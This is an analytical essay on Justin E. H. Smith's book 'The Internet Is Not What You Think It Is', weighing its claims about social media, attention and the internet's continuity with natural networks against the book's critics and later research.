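# Justin E. H. Smith's "The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is": its argument and its critics

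## The book, what it means by "the internet", and how reviewers judged it

Princeton University Press published Justin E. H. Smith's short book *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, subtitled *A History, a Philosophy, a Warning*, in March 2022. Smith makes three main claims. He argues that the internet is a recent form of the signalling at a distance that living things, including people, have always done. He also argues that a hope dating back to the seventeenth century, that people could live in peace by handing their reasoning over to machines, has failed. Finally, he argues that social media, where most users spend their time online, damage people's attention and their understanding of themselves.

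Smith, born in Nevada in 1972, is a professor of the history and philosophy of science in Paris and now publishes as Justin Smith-Ruiu. He wrote his dissertation on Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician who appears in nearly every part of this book. His previous book was *Irrationality: A History of the Dark Side of Reason* (2019). Since 2020 he has written an online newsletter, The Hinternet.

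### From a "rant" to a book

The book grew out of Smith's essay *It's All Over*, published in The Point in January 2019. In the acknowledgements, reprinted in the Spanish edition, *Internet no es lo que pensamos* (Smith, 2023), he calls the essay the germ of the book and the nearest thing to a viral success he has ever had.

The essay is a first-person lament. Smith complains that a writer can spend days on a sentence and then find that the internet has already produced countless sentences much like it, and he compares writers now to weavers in the Industrial Revolution. He describes the "bingo cards" that circulate online, grids of everything a certain type of person will supposedly say, which let an opponent point to a square instead of answering. Smith had thought he admired the political scientist Adolph Reed Jr. because he had read his work and found it sound. Then an acquaintance remarked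 on social media that Reed makes a convenient ally for a certain kind of white male leftist, and Smith felt as if someone had told him he was running the wrong program. He concludes that technology companies turn people into data, and that people then start to treat their own convictions as output. He expects both liberal democracy and the individual human subject to disappear, though he also wonders whether, at 46, he is simply getting old.

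Three years later, Smith called the essay a "rant" in *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, an interview with Crockett (2022) for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He said the book turned out very different in tone and argument because it has "serious scholarly philosophical theses to defend". While writing it, he drew on older interests, such as what counts as a system or an organised being. The 2019 essay discusses looms as machines that put weavers out of work, while the book's fourth chapter treats a loom as an ancestor of the computer. The essay also presents history as leading up to a catastrophe, but Smith told Crockett that people who learn how free minds first conceived these tools can work out "how not to be dominated by these things".

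The tone changed less than Smith suggests, though. His introduction opens with bots, troll campaigns, mass harassment and the rise of an internet troll to the American presidency, and says that if one could put the internet on trial, "its crime would be a crime against humanity". The book also keeps the essay's central fear of an algorithmic self-image, the habit of seeing oneself as a set of data points because machines and platforms treat people that way.

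Smith wrote a good part of the book on a fellowship at the New York Public Library in 2019–20, where he had gone to finish a different one. Its plan is as follows:

- Introduction, "Let us calculate!": the charges against social media, and Leibniz's expectation that machines would one day settle disputes.
- Chapter 1, "A Sudden Acceleration": what Smith thinks is really new about the present, above all the trade in attention.
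- Chapter 2, "The Ecology of the Internet": signalling among whales, plants and other living things.
- Chapter 3, "The Reckoning Engine and the Thinking Machine": Leibniz's mechanical calculator, and whether a machine could think.
- Chapter 4, "'How closely woven the web': The Internet as Loom": what computing owes to the automatic silk loom, with a defence of metaphor.
- Chapter 5, "A Window on the World": Smith's own reading online, mostly on Wikipedia, during the first pandemic lockdown.

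The introduction and first chapter fill 56 of the book's 174 pages, according to the contents page reproduced on the Czech library site Obálky knih. About two thirds of the book therefore covers subjects other than the complaint that would have drawn readers of the essay, and several of the reviewers' objections to Smith arise from that part.

### Why social media stand for the whole

In engineering terms the internet is the network of networks that communicate through a shared family of protocols, TCP/IP. The World Wide Web is one part of it, and Facebook, Twitter and their like are a small part of the Web. Smith says early on that his own use of the word is far from technical and that his main subject is social media. To Crockett he spoke of the "phenomenological or the salient internet", by which he meant the part that holds people's eyes for most of their waking day. (Phenomenology is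 the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the side of the person having it.)

Smith gives two reasons for using "the internet" to mean social media, both in a passage that the blogger Belshaw quotes at length in *Highlights from 'The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is'*. The first is that people already use the word this way. A Twitter user who tells an opponent to "get off the internet" means Twitter. Smith calls this a "reverse synecdoche", because a synecdoche commonly names a part to mean the whole, as when "hands" means sailors, while here the name of the whole means a part. The second reason is that social media are the most salient part of the internet. Plants on earth outweigh animals more than two hundred times over, yet people who talk about "life on earth" mostly have animals in mind. Similarly, Smith writes, social media "are where the life is on the internet".

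The comparison also works against Smith. Animals depend on plants, so explaining why they flourish in one place and die out in another requires looking at the vegetation. Similarly, explaining what happens in the feed requires looking at everything underneath it.

Michael Eby (2022) makes roughly this objection in *The Sophist Network*, a review for The Nation. He calls the restriction myopic and lists what it excludes: online commerce and its logistics, the collection of data from transactions, server farms and the electricity they need, the ranking of search results, food delivery and ride-hailing platforms, and the enormous amount of human labour behind it all. His sharper point is that if people say "the internet" when they mean social media, a book with this title should correct that mistake, not adopt it as Smith does. Graham McAleer, in Law & Liberty's *Welcome to the Internet*, liked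 the book much better than Eby but noted similar omissions: the internet's geopolitics, its energy consumption, the diplomatic bargaining behind its infrastructure, its break-up in China and Russia, the dark web, and the rivalry over the minerals used in the machines.

Smith is entitled to restrict his subject, and doing so answers part of this criticism. If the claim is that an endless feed spoils people's ability to attend to anything for long, then the data centre's electricity bill is irrelevant, and so is most of McAleer's list.

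But Smith doesn't stay within the subject he picked. One of his running examples is Spotify, a music service. He complains that bills and tax returns have moved into the same device as friendships and quarrels, which is a complaint about the smartphone. He calls the internet a "universal surveillance device", and much of the surveillance he has in mind would need the searches and transactions on Eby's list. He also writes that attention-seeking is now literally the largest industry in the world, a claim nobody can assess without looking at other industries. When he turns to whales in the second chapter, "the internet" has to mean the network, or communication at a distance in general, rather than Facebook.

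While defending online archives and observatories, Smith told Crockett that there is "confusion" about what people do online, because they tend to treat social media as "the paradigm of internet usage". He had a good point, but it is hard to reconcile with his own introduction, which treats social media the same way. The restriction to social media makes his claims about attention fairly easy to defend, but it does little to help his claims about the economy or the internet's place in nature.

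David Beer (2022), a sociologist at the University of York, had nearly the opposite worry in *The Internet Is Only What You Think It Is*, a review for the magazine Berfrois. He suspected that the phenomenological internet might be larger than the technical one, since it includes every experience and feeling that the network provokes. Smith's remarks to Crockett support this. Smith said that driving through a state park until the phone shows no service feels as if someone had suspended gravity. A driver there loses maps and messages as much as Twitter. Readers also differ on what the phenomenological internet includes. Ryan Kemp (2022), in *The Dream of Electric Sheep*, includes Google, while Eby takes Smith to mean Facebook and Twitter.

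Beer also raises a problem of evidence. Platforms sort what each user sees according to that user's data, so a writer who reasons from his own experience online sees the internet from "a single node". Beer grants that Smith knows the experience is fragmented, but Smith still uses his own habits as examples. One professor's experience of his feed is weak evidence about how billions of other people experience theirs. This seems a more serious problem than the missing server farms, because it affects the one area where the restriction was supposed to help.

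### The reviews

Most reviews were favourable. Kirkus Reviews, in December 2021, called the book a "worthy critique" and a "thoughtful book-length essay". Publishers Weekly (2022) found it an "enlightening survey" with some weaknesses. Eric Banks, in the online magazine 4Columns on 18 March 2022, praised Smith for encouraging scepticism towards the technology industry's claims while honouring pioneers such as Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who foresaw what computers might do. Charlie Huenemann also reviewed it favourably in 3 Quarks Daily. The two hostile reviews came from Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review on 28 March, and Eby, on 1 August 2022.

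Reviewers disagreed most about Smith's range. Trevor Quirk, in Bookforum's *Net Loss*, described the book as moving from Proust to 1940s hunting gadgets and from Melanesian masks to the video game Grand Theft Auto, and decided that in a book about networks such range "becomes something of a method". Joshua Judd Porter, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, knew of nobody who had made the case against social media as succinctly, but while reading a seventeenth-century tale of islanders who talk over long distances using sponges, he wondered what it had to do with social media. Eby saw a "largely incoherent, jumble of anecdotes".

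These three descriptions are of the same feature, but they differ on whether the anecdotes have to lead anywhere. Quirk treats the connectedness itself as the discovery. Eby asks which of the troubles in the first chapter the long history explains, and concludes that it explains none of them and that Smith never finds what went wrong, though he set out to. Smith's own comments give Eby some support. He told Crockett that his philosophy of why social media are so terrible is "just basic economics", that he wasn't sure this counts as philosophy, and that he had no policy solutions. If economics is the cause, the whales and the looms must serve some other purpose. Geordie Williamson, in Australian Book Review's *Hope in affliction* (July 2022), suggests that the history keeps open the possibility that the internet could have been, and could still be, something else. Williamson admired the book,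 but he too noticed that after widening the context so far, it comes back to the existing platforms, and that "there is no off switch".

Reviewers disagree about what Smith's economic explanation is. Porter attributes to Smith the view that capitalism explains why the old hopes failed, while Eby points out that the word "capitalism" never appears in the book. Both can be right, since Smith writes at length about companies that make money from their users' attention, but the disagreement suggests that sympathetic readers supply much of the theory themselves.

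Donoghue argues that the book contains none of the history, philosophy or warning about the internet that its subtitle promises. He is plainly wrong about the warning, since Smith says in the introduction that the internet is addictive, warps lives through algorithms, escapes democratic control and spies on everyone. Donoghue has a better case on history, at least for readers who expect to read about engineers. Smith devotes no chapter to ARPANET, the American military network of 1969 from which the internet descends, and instead gives a history of ideas about machines and communication. On philosophy, Donoghue's best evidence is a passage on page 146 where Smith is still asking where analogy ends and metaphor begins. That is late in the book to be defining terms, but the question is the topic of that chapter, so the passage hardly proves that Smith had lost track of his argument.

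Reviewers disagreed about the prose. McAleer thought the writing excellent, but he headed the last part of his review "Underbaked" and said that the book, like *Irrationality*, had left him wanting more. Publishers Weekly complained of jargon and some pretension, citing the title of the loom chapter. Donoghue found the prose pompous throughout and noticed the mannerisms of Twitter in it. Belshaw gave the book four and a half stars out of five but found too much Leibniz in it. Beer, who listened to the audiobook, enjoyed its spoken quality but thought that Smith's habit of opposing whatever is popular on social media might distract readers from the main arguments. Smith himself told Crockett that he threw in the final chapter as "a bit of a head-scratcher".

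It is harder to tell how some of the more prominent reviewers judged the book. Christine Rosen reviewed it for the Wall Street Journal in March 2022. Her opening paragraphs, reprinted in RealClearHistory's *Internet Is a 'Crime Against Humanity'* (2022), set out Smith's case against Silicon Valley's story of steady progress without judging it. Kyle Chayka wrote about Smith in The New Yorker, and the publisher's selected praise, as listed on Hoopla, quotes his phrase about Smith's "questing mind", a compliment to the author that reveals little about the argument. Reviews in scholarly journals came later. Andrew Hui reviewed the book for Critical Inquiry in October 2023, and Erwin Warkentin's two-page review, *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is* (2023), appeared in The European Legacy.

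## How social media harms attention and self-understanding, according to Smith

Smith gives two lists of problems within a dozen pages, and they are easy to confuse. The one in the introduction covers addiction, algorithms, the lack of democratic control and surveillance, all of which concern freedom. An addict, in his sense, follows a short-term desire (to check the phone) against a longer-term one (to finish the novel, or to be the sort of person who finishes novels). In *Internet no es lo que crees que es*, a Spanish translation of the book, Smith (2024) compares several kinds of unfree people, including a Uyghur in a Chinese detention camp, a climber pinned under a fallen tree and an idler hooked on soap operas. He then claims that the internet limits freedom in all these respects, though it hardly limits freedom in the way the fallen tree does.

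In the first chapter he lists four changes that he considers genuinely new:

- **Exploitation.** Companies used to exploit people's labour in order to extract resources. Now people's lives are themselves the resource.
- **Attention.** This new trade threatens people's ability to attend to things in a way that helps them thrive.
- **One device.** Nearly everything people do now passes through a single screen, which has become compulsory.
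- **Data points.** Companies see people as sets of data, which gives rise to the algorithmic self-image.

Smith's complaints about the internet only have to describe real harms, but the changes he identifies also have to be new. Compulsive habits are not new, as his example of the soap-opera viewer shows. Surveillance and the lack of democratic control appear only among the complaints, while the single device appears only among the changes.

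Attention connects the two lists, because Smith treats addiction as one side of a wider "crisis of attention". His argument about it runs roughly like this:

1. Sustained attention is part of a good and moral life.
2. Social media companies earn more the longer people keep looking.
3. They therefore design their products to move people quickly from one thing to the next.
4. So their business works against human thriving.

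### Why attention is a moral matter

Smith calls attention "irreducibly, a moral state", in a passage that the bookseller Porchlight Books quotes in its 2022 review. His remarks on reading a novel, which the blogger Marco copied into his 2022 notes on the book at earthli, show why. To attend to something, Smith writes, is to give up control over what it means to you and to let it become unfamiliar. A reader may start out condemning a narrator and by the end have let his world in, without necessarily approving of him. Smith counts this as a moral commitment. People can withhold the same commitment from each other, as when someone dismisses an opponent as a "bot" and so avoids taking another mind seriously.

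He also uses a duck-hunting example that draws on the conservationist Aldo Leopold. A duck call can be part of the hunt, but a hunter who relies so heavily on gadgets that he stops watching ducks has begun to do something else. Smith compares social media to a gadget that only counts the dead ducks, publishes the number and invites everybody to comment on the hunter's ranking.

Eby finds all this banal. He says Smith goes through the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa, Descartes and William James to reach a point that any self-help book could have made. That is a little unfair to Smith's example of the novel. Self-help books mostly recommend concentration because it makes people calm or productive, whereas Smith values it because it lets them attend to someone else.

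Long attention can also serve bad ends, which is a harder problem for Smith. A stalker, for example, attends closely to his victim for months. Smith could reply that the stalker never gives up control over what the victim means to him. But then the definition of attention no longer depends on how long it lasts, and one minute of real listening may be worth more than eight hours of staring. Smith's complaint about feeds is mostly that people attend to each thing too briefly, but his moral argument is about the quality of their attention.

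Porter thinks a reader can reject Smith's account only by denying that focused attention matters or that wasting human potential is a shame. But a reader who accepts both can still dispute Smith's claims about business.

### How the feed makes money

Smith dates the trouble to about 2011. In the early days of Facebook, he told Crockett, users saw everything their contacts posted in the order they posted it, a stream he calls the "fire hose". Then he began to see "a lot more stupid stuff", and posts that nudged him one way or another. Facebook had begun choosing what to show him because, he says, it earns more when people keep watching and refreshing. In an Irish Times interview, *The dark side of the internet* (2023), he also points to the smartphone. People used to visit websites from a desktop computer, but many younger people now know the internet mainly through feeds in apps, a shift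 he compares to "switching from cocaine to crack".

The 2011 date is weakly supported. It rests on one user's memory of his own feed, and elsewhere Smith says things went wrong in the mid-2010s, or in the 2010s as a whole. Eby complains that the new economic model appears in 2011 without explanation. But the argument requires only that companies stopped showing posts in chronological order and began selecting them in a way that serves their revenue, whatever the exact year.

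Smith is less convincing when he argues that companies' interest in long screen time leads to fleeting attention. A company that wants hours of screen time could get them by showing long films. Smith points out that cinema went from films of under a minute in the 1890s to Andy Warhol's *Empire* (1964), which lasts more than eight hours. Marco responds to Smith's suggestion that online arts might one day demand the commitment of a weighty novel by asking whether he has heard of video games. Smith therefore needs a further reason why interrupting users should be profitable. He writes that the model maximises "solicitations upon a user's attention" and keeps that attention from settling anywhere, and Kemp likewise says that the companies have a financial stake in training users to flit. Neither quite explains why, but one can infer that each new item gives the company another chance to place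 an advertisement and another reaction to record.

That argument fits feeds well enough, but it fits podcasts and long videos less well. *The Great Subduction* (Hinternet Editorial Board, 2024), an essay in Smith's own newsletter, describes the rise of these longer formats. Its examples include two-hour recordings of people making clicking sounds with their mouths. Some people use such videos to fall asleep, so they are weak evidence of concentration, but platforms evidently have room for very long recordings as well as very short ones.

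Smith describes attention extraction as harvesting a natural resource, with users as "data-cows", and says that people's data now drives the main economy more than their labour does. Eby replies that advertisers pay for the attention, so Facebook depends on what the rest of the economy can afford to spend on advertising. Eby adds that seeing an advertisement doesn't guarantee a purchase, and that because customers have limited money, showing them more advertisements eventually stops being profitable.

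This is a good reply to the claim about the main economy, because an industry that depends on other industries' marketing budgets can't easily have replaced them. It is a much weaker reply to the claim about harm. Facebook can charge for advertising space whether or not the ads sell anything, so it still has a reason to keep people looking.

The comparison with a natural resource has other difficulties. Smith says that bots are like cardboard cows, because they have no attention to give. Marco answers that the crude tools companies use to measure attention can still count bots, and those measurements are what advertisers see. Porter takes the comparison further than Smith's argument allows. He writes that the oil industry damages the world as a by-product, whereas on the internet "the destruction of the human is itself the source of value". But the companies make their money from people's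 time, so a user who flourished while looking at the screen for hours would be worth just as much to them.

Eby also points out that billboards, magazines, newspapers, radio and television carried advertising long before Facebook. Smith has an answer to this in a line McAleer quotes in his Law & Liberty review: print relied on "a technology incapable of reading those readers in turn". A newspaper could not rearrange its pages while someone was reading it. The difference is real, though it means the feedback is new, not the sale of attention.

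Eby's best question is what Smith would have against a Facebook funded by subscriptions instead of advertising. Such a company would have one less reason to interrupt people, but it would still need them to renew, and habitual users are more likely to do so. Porchlight's reviewer would love Twitter to become a user-owned cooperative but isn't sure this would make it "any less of a distraction machine". If that doubt is right, the format is part of the problem, and Smith is too quick to say that nothing about the technology itself seems to explain the failure.

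The same question helps with the dispute between Eby and Porter over capitalism. The word is indeed missing from the introduction, even where Smith writes about private companies and their lack of responsibility to society. Porter's view that Smith blames capitalism rests on the passage where Smith says the economic model probably explains the failure. That is a fair reading, but "economic model" could also mean only advertising, which a company might replace with subscriptions and still be capitalist. Smith did speak of "free market capitalism" to The Irish Times a year later, but only to say that people in the West can lose their jobs over a viral video, much as a Chinese citizen can lose points for jaywalking.

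### Seeing oneself as data

Advertising explains even less of the harm Smith sees to self-understanding, since two of his main examples are Spotify, which sells subscriptions, and Uber, which sells rides.

Smith argues that people gradually come to see themselves as algorithms describe them. The process begins with information companies, whose systems favour people who are easy to read as data. He thinks opinions do better when they are dogmatic enough for software to classify, and that an author who has to promote a book online gradually turns into a brand. Smith recalls the hero of Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, an émigré who cannot tell which parts of an American newspaper are advertisements, and says that he can no longer tell which parts of himself are.

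Spotify is an example of how this might happen with taste. Smith told Crockett that listeners who let the service choose the next song no longer recognise that they are beings who could choose it on a whim. According to McAleer, Smith also complains that Spotify leads listeners from one song to similar songs but not to earlier versions of the same song, which may be decades old or in another language. He objects, too, to a partnership between Spotify and the genealogy company Ancestry that offered people music to match their DNA, arguing that a woman who needs a test to find out that she is partly Irish has no more inborn feeling for Celtic music than anyone else.

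Uber uses points, as a video game does, to keep its drivers working, and Smith thinks this changes how people understand work. He sees the same thing in people who log their heart rate, their blood sugar or the minutes they spend standing. They risk assuming that these figures are all there is to know about themselves, and so misunderstanding the ancient Greek oracle's command to "know thyself."

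Smith overreaches when he calls it "inevitable" that people will come to see themselves as companies see them. An Uber driver can chase points because she needs to pay the rent, without thinking of her life as a game. Marco found that the language app Duolingo gave him fewer points for harder material and pushed him down its rankings, and he concluded that users have to avoid the game to learn anything. His experience supports Smith's claim about the pressure on users, but it also shows that a user can recognize that pressure. Marco also doubts that the change is new, since society has always valued people for what they have to offer. To answer him, Smith would have to show that constant measurement alters how people see themselves, but his examples mostly show only that people are being measured.

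### What experiments can add

Smith concedes that complaints about distraction are old. Banks notes his remark that people raised the same alarm in the century and a half after Gutenberg began printing. Smith also mentions an older loss: medieval scholars generally held that they knew a thing only once they had memorized it, a standard that modern readers gave up. He concludes that something valuable disappeared each time, though one could also conclude that the present worry will fade. He allows that the internet, like cinema, may yet produce works that demand long concentration. His position is consistent but makes his argument less novel, because if printing also scattered people's attention, only the business that now profits from distraction is new.

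Experiments can partly test whether phones and feeds weaken attention. In 2025 Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues published *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, a month-long randomised trial with 467 participants. An app blocked the internet on one group's phones for the first two weeks and on the other group's for the second two. Calls and texts still worked, and people could go online from a computer. The block improved performance on a computer task that requires steady concentration by about as much as performance usually declines over ten years of ageing.

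The largest recent survey of the evidence on short videos, such as those on TikTok, is *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, a meta-analysis that Nguyen and colleagues also published in 2025. They pooled 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that heavier use was associated with poorer attention. The correlation was −0.38, a moderate link that would account for about a seventh of the variation in attention between people. It doesn't show which causes which, since people who already struggle to concentrate may prefer short videos.

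The trial is better evidence of cause, but it tested something broader than social media. The block took away maps, email and shopping along with Twitter, and it left Facebook available on a laptop. So the trial supports Smith's worry about a single device that is always at hand more directly than his worry about ranked feeds. Participants improved within two weeks, which also suggests that people can recover at least some of what they lose. Neither study measures whether a reader can let a novel change him, which is Smith's main concern, and someone who never listens to other people could still score well on a concentration task.

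### Remedies

Many participants in the trial did not keep the block running for the full two weeks, although they had volunteered for it. This would not surprise Smith, who told Crockett that "the devil's ultimate trick" is to convince people one by one that the problem is their own weak character. He said that changes in individual behaviour will not solve a problem this large.

Smith is less forgiving of himself in the book, where he calls his hours of scrolling through Twitter a moral failure, both his own and that of those who profit from it, in a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly. The two views are compatible, because he can be to blame for his own scrolling even if personal weakness doesn't explain why billions of people do the same. His view of willpower is harder to reconcile with his one practical suggestion, that cultivating one's attention is a form of resistance to an economy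 that extracts it, because individuals have to do that for themselves. Eby dismisses the book's ending, with its praise of Wikipedia, as "a mental wellness plan", and even Porter, who admired the book, ends by saying that someone else will have to explain how to fix things.

Smith also told Crockett that it would be "terrible" for a government to seize the platforms and run them as a public utility. He thinks the United States and China are already moving, under different laws, towards the same system of algorithms that limit people's identities. Yet in the introduction he likens social media to a public utility and quotes the political theorist Michael Walzer's principle that "what touches all should be decided by all". If neither companies nor the state should decide, some other body must, perhaps a cooperative or a charity. Smith says a site for debate without profit-seeking algorithms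 is possible, but that it is hard to know yet what one would look like.

*The Great Subduction*, published in December 2024 and signed by the Hinternet Editorial Board, returns to the question. The board calls the technology giants pirates but argues that state control of the internet would be worse. It disagrees with Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, whose book *Technofeudalism* (2023) proposes that the state take over the social media companies. Users could then carry their followers between platforms, with a single government-issued identity for life. The board grants that a takeover might bring badly needed reforms, such as openness about algorithms, but it compares the lifelong identity to Soviet internal passports.

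The board also rejects Varoufakis's comparison of users to serfs who work a lord's land. It thinks they are closer to the lord's turnips, because machines now profit by farming people, and it proposes the name "posthuman capitalism". The board thus uses "capitalism", the word Eby had found missing, two years later and connects it to Smith's earlier claim that people's lives have become the resource.

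The essay, though, makes Smith's position on remedies stricter than the one he gave Crockett, when he objected to seizing the companies. The board recalls the book as opposing "excessive interference by governments" in how companies manage their algorithms and interfaces, which might rule out much ordinary regulation. The objection about passports doesn't apply to such regulation. A parliament could make companies publish how they rank posts, or let users take their followers elsewhere, without owning the companies or giving anyone a lifelong number.

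## The claim that the internet continues natural and older human networks

The first of the book's three main claims, the continuity thesis, is that the internet is not a radical break with the past. In the second chapter, which turns from companies to whales, elephants and beans, Smith asks whether the internet, like the telegraph and the telephone, might be "an outgrowth latent from the beginning in what we have always done". Elsewhere he is firmer. Williamson, in Australian Book Review, quotes him calling the internet "only the most recent permutation" of behaviours as deeply rooted in the species as storytelling and friendship.

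The thesis combines claims of very different strength:

- The resemblance claim: the internet has the same kind of structure as certain networks in nature.
- The shared-drive claim: people use the internet to satisfy an urge to stay in touch that many other species also have.
- The outgrowth claim: the internet is itself a natural product of the human species, as a web is of a spider.

Two things can have a similar structure without having the same function; a river delta branches much like a lung but does not breathe. Evidence of resemblance therefore gives little support to the other two claims.

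### Which example supports which claim

Whales and elephants best fit the claim that humans and other animals share a drive to communicate over distance. Sperm whales click underwater, and elephants stamp on the ground so that others far away feel the vibrations. Smith told Crockett that members of a species widely tend to develop ways of "staying in touch intimately across distances", and that people were not fully living up to this norm until the last few centuries. Eby, summarizing the book, writes that sperm whales hear each other from opposite ends of the earth. This greatly overstates the range of their clicks, which carry for kilometres or tens of kilometres, though that is still well beyond sight.

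Plants fit the claim less well. Tomatoes, tobacco and lima beans release chemicals into the air that prompt neighbours of the same species to start their own defences. Smith counts any signalling at a distance between living things as telecommunication, so this qualifies, but it is a stretch to call it a drive to stay in touch, because a damaged leaf may give off chemicals whether or not anything is growing downwind. Smith also denies that a slime mould's movements are about anything, and he says that meaning enters a computer network only where a conscious person is looking at a screen. By that standard, a bean plant's chemical signal is closer to the current in a cable than to a message someone sends through it.

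Smith's example of the fungal threads that connect the roots of different trees is part of the resemblance claim. The threads physically form a network, and Smith compares the movement of nutrients along them to packet switching, which splits internet messages into small pieces and routes each separately.

McAleer, in Law & Liberty, explains that for Smith a spider's web is less a tool than the spider's way of sensing the world, and that the internet does the same for people. But a web mainly extends one spider's senses, so it is better evidence for the outgrowth claim, because it shows that a species can by nature make something outside its own body.

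Smith defends the claim that the internet is an outgrowth of nature mainly by arguing that no clear line separates nature from technology. People call a farmed pig "artificial" because humans have shaped it for their own ends. Some fungi also farm algae, so either fungi have technology too or, as Smith prefers to put it, human technology is "natural technique". In an earlier essay, *The Internet of Snails* (Smith, 2015), he borrowed a related argument from the anthropologist Tim Ingold. A child learns both walking, which seems natural, and cycling, which seems artificial, by practising among other people, and can learn neither without the right body and surroundings.

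Smith concedes that whales clicking in the ocean and people clicking online are "categorically different", because whales have always done it and many people remember life without the internet. He then tries to narrow the gap by pointing to the shell necklaces that Palaeolithic people sent over long distances, which carried meaning much as letters do. He even says that speaking to someone in a normal voice is already telecommunication.

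That last step weakens Smith's argument considerably. If ordinary speech counts as telecommunication, people have always telecommunicated and the thesis holds, but it applies equally to a chat across the kitchen table. If telecommunication requires real distance, the thesis is more interesting, but the gap Smith conceded is a problem again.

### The snail telegraph

Smith's favourite evidence from human history is a fraudulent device called the "pasilalinic sympathetic compass". Jules Allix, a former law student and radical politician, described it in the Paris newspaper La Presse in October 1850. He credited it to Jacques Toussaint Benoît, an occultist from the south of France, and to an American called Biat. According to Allix, two snails that have mated stay joined by an invisible fluid, so that disturbing one makes the other move, however far apart they are. The device had two boxes,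 each with a snail for every letter. To send an L, an operator would prod the L snail, and its mate in the other box would stir.

Smith's essay describes the demonstration in Benoît's apartment. A prospective investor, the gymnasium owner Hippolyte Triat, sat at one box behind a curtain and Allix at the other, while Benoît kept finding reasons to walk between them. Allix spelled out *gymnase* in Triat's honour and received *lumière divine* ("divine light") in reply. By one later and possibly embellished account, Triat angrily demanded a second trial, and Benoît agreed but then disappeared. Allix had meanwhile promised the public models the size of a pocket watch, using snails no larger than a pinhead, which would bring people the world's newspapers and the debates in parliament.

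Smith's 2015 essay attributes both the invention and the disappearance to Benoît, but in a 2020 version quoted in *Escargotic Commotion* (Congdon, 2020), Allix himself claims the invention and runs off with the investors' money. Congdon also noticed the problem after looking the device up on Wikipedia. The discrepancy doesn't affect Smith's moral that even a liar can do "the important work of imagining future possibilities", or the fact that people wanted instant, portable communication long before anyone could build it.

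The snail example supports a weaker claim than this, because the electric telegraph already existed by 1850. Allix cited recent telegraph research in Munich and Pisa and advertised his compass as a telegraph without the wires, so he was wishing for a better version of an existing device.

Smith's older examples avoid this difficulty because they predate the telegraph and so could not have copied it. In 1657 the English philosopher Kenelm Digby told an audience in Montpellier that a powder applied to a weapon could heal the wound it had made, even at a distance. An anonymous pamphlet of 1688 proposed a use for this at sea. Sailors would take along a dog wounded with a knife, and every day at noon a person in London would put salt on the knife. The dog would yelp, and the sailors would know the time in London and could work out their longitude. However, Smith acknowledges in a footnote that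 the pamphlet is generally thought to be satire. If so, it shows that people could imagine such a signal, but not that they wanted one.

Allix's design also lacked a shared system that could carry anybody's message to anybody else, which is what makes the internet a network. He had imagined only private lines between pairs of users. Smith jokes that the design would have needed "server" snails that had mated with many others. Without them, a thousand subscribers who all wanted to reach one another would need 499,500 separate links. Each link would need one mated pair of snails for each of the 25 letters, or about 12.5 million pairs in total.

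These stories support the claim of a shared drive in humans. Smith adds that fantasies about sending or recording voices may have helped prompt the search for real devices. To show that, he would need evidence of an inventor who had such a fantasy in mind while working.

### Metaphor as evidence

Much of the continuity thesis depends on metaphors, and Smith openly defends them. He describes the history of science as largely a history of metaphors, in which researchers carry habits of thought from one field into another and sometimes discover something. He thinks it is significant "when the human mind keeps returning inexorably to the same metaphors". His main example is thread and cloth. Ancient philosophers described the universe as woven, people still speak of the social fabric, and journalists write about a "cosmic web" of galaxies.

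Smith is careful about what such comparisons prove. He writes that snails and galaxies both exemplify the Fibonacci sequence, and that it is "meaningful and true" to say so, although nothing else follows from it. More precisely, many shells and spiral galaxies approximate a logarithmic spiral, a curve that widens by the same factor with every turn. A snail produces one by adding new shell at the opening in proportion to its size, while a galaxy's arms form through the motion and gravity of stars and gas. The likeness is real, but we can't infer from it how either shape formed. Smith's comparisons between the internet and natural networks should be held to the same standard, since they can be accurate without showing a common origin.

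McAleer doubts that recurring metaphors show even that much. He draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that the mind naturally moves from one idea to another that resembles it. On this view, people keep finding webs everywhere because their minds follow familiar associations, so the repetition is evidence about minds.

The forest example lends McAleer some support. Scientists were already using the phrase "wood-wide web", obviously modeled on the World Wide Web, in the 1990s, and Smith's 2015 essay cites a BBC article about plants using "an internet of fungus". Some of the resemblance a writer finds between the internet and a forest therefore comes from how the forest was described. Smith recognized this danger in the same essay, where he recalled the philosophers who saw the universe as clockwork after clocks had improved, and admitted that the charge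 of "runaway analogizing cannot be decisively refuted".

Hume's point weakens the argument that a metaphor must be true because people keep using it, but whales click whether or not anyone compares their clicks to anything. McAleer also offers a rival explanation from the psychoanalyst Darian Leader, who thinks phones keep people's hands busy, as fans, pipes and cigarettes once did. Leader's explanation also appeals to an old human need, but one that has nothing to do with communication. Since two such different histories both fit the phone, the fit is weak evidence for either.

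### Do trees really use the fungi to communicate?

In 2023, a year after the book came out, the ecologists Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema challenged three popular claims about the fungal networks Smith uses as an example. Their review in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* argued that biased citation and over-interpretation had led to popular ideas that go well beyond the evidence, such as damaged trees warning their offspring. According to *Do trees really ‘talk’ to each other through underground fungal networks?* (University of Alberta, 2023), they accept that the networks exist but see no strong evidence that trees or seedlings benefit from them.

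Defenders of the research have since answered the critics point by point. They describe forests as connected systems full of complex interactions, and say that fundamental shifts in knowledge always meet resistance. That may be true, but mistaken ideas also meet resistance, so the dispute has to be settled with field evidence.

Smith's claim of resemblance holds up, because fungal threads do link some plants. His picture of a tree that has "enlisted" a fungus to pass on its messages is much less secure. Even if plenty of material does travel through the threads, the exchange isn't always mutual. *Where the Wood Wide Web Narrative Went Wrong* (Jones, Hoeksema and Karst, 2023) describes plants on the forest floor that make no sugar of their own and use the fungi to take it from trees. McAleer found Smith's book hopeful partly because of lichen, in which a fungus and an alga live together, but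 a natural network can also let one organism exploit another.

### The Jacquard loom

Smith's comparison with the loom, unlike those with whales and fungi, rests on a documented borrowing. Joseph Marie Jacquard's silk loom, from the early 1800s, read its patterns from a chain of punched cards, one for each row of the design. Where a card had a hole, a rod passed through and the loom raised the corresponding thread; otherwise the thread stayed down. A weaver could therefore produce a different cloth by changing the cards, without rebuilding the machine.

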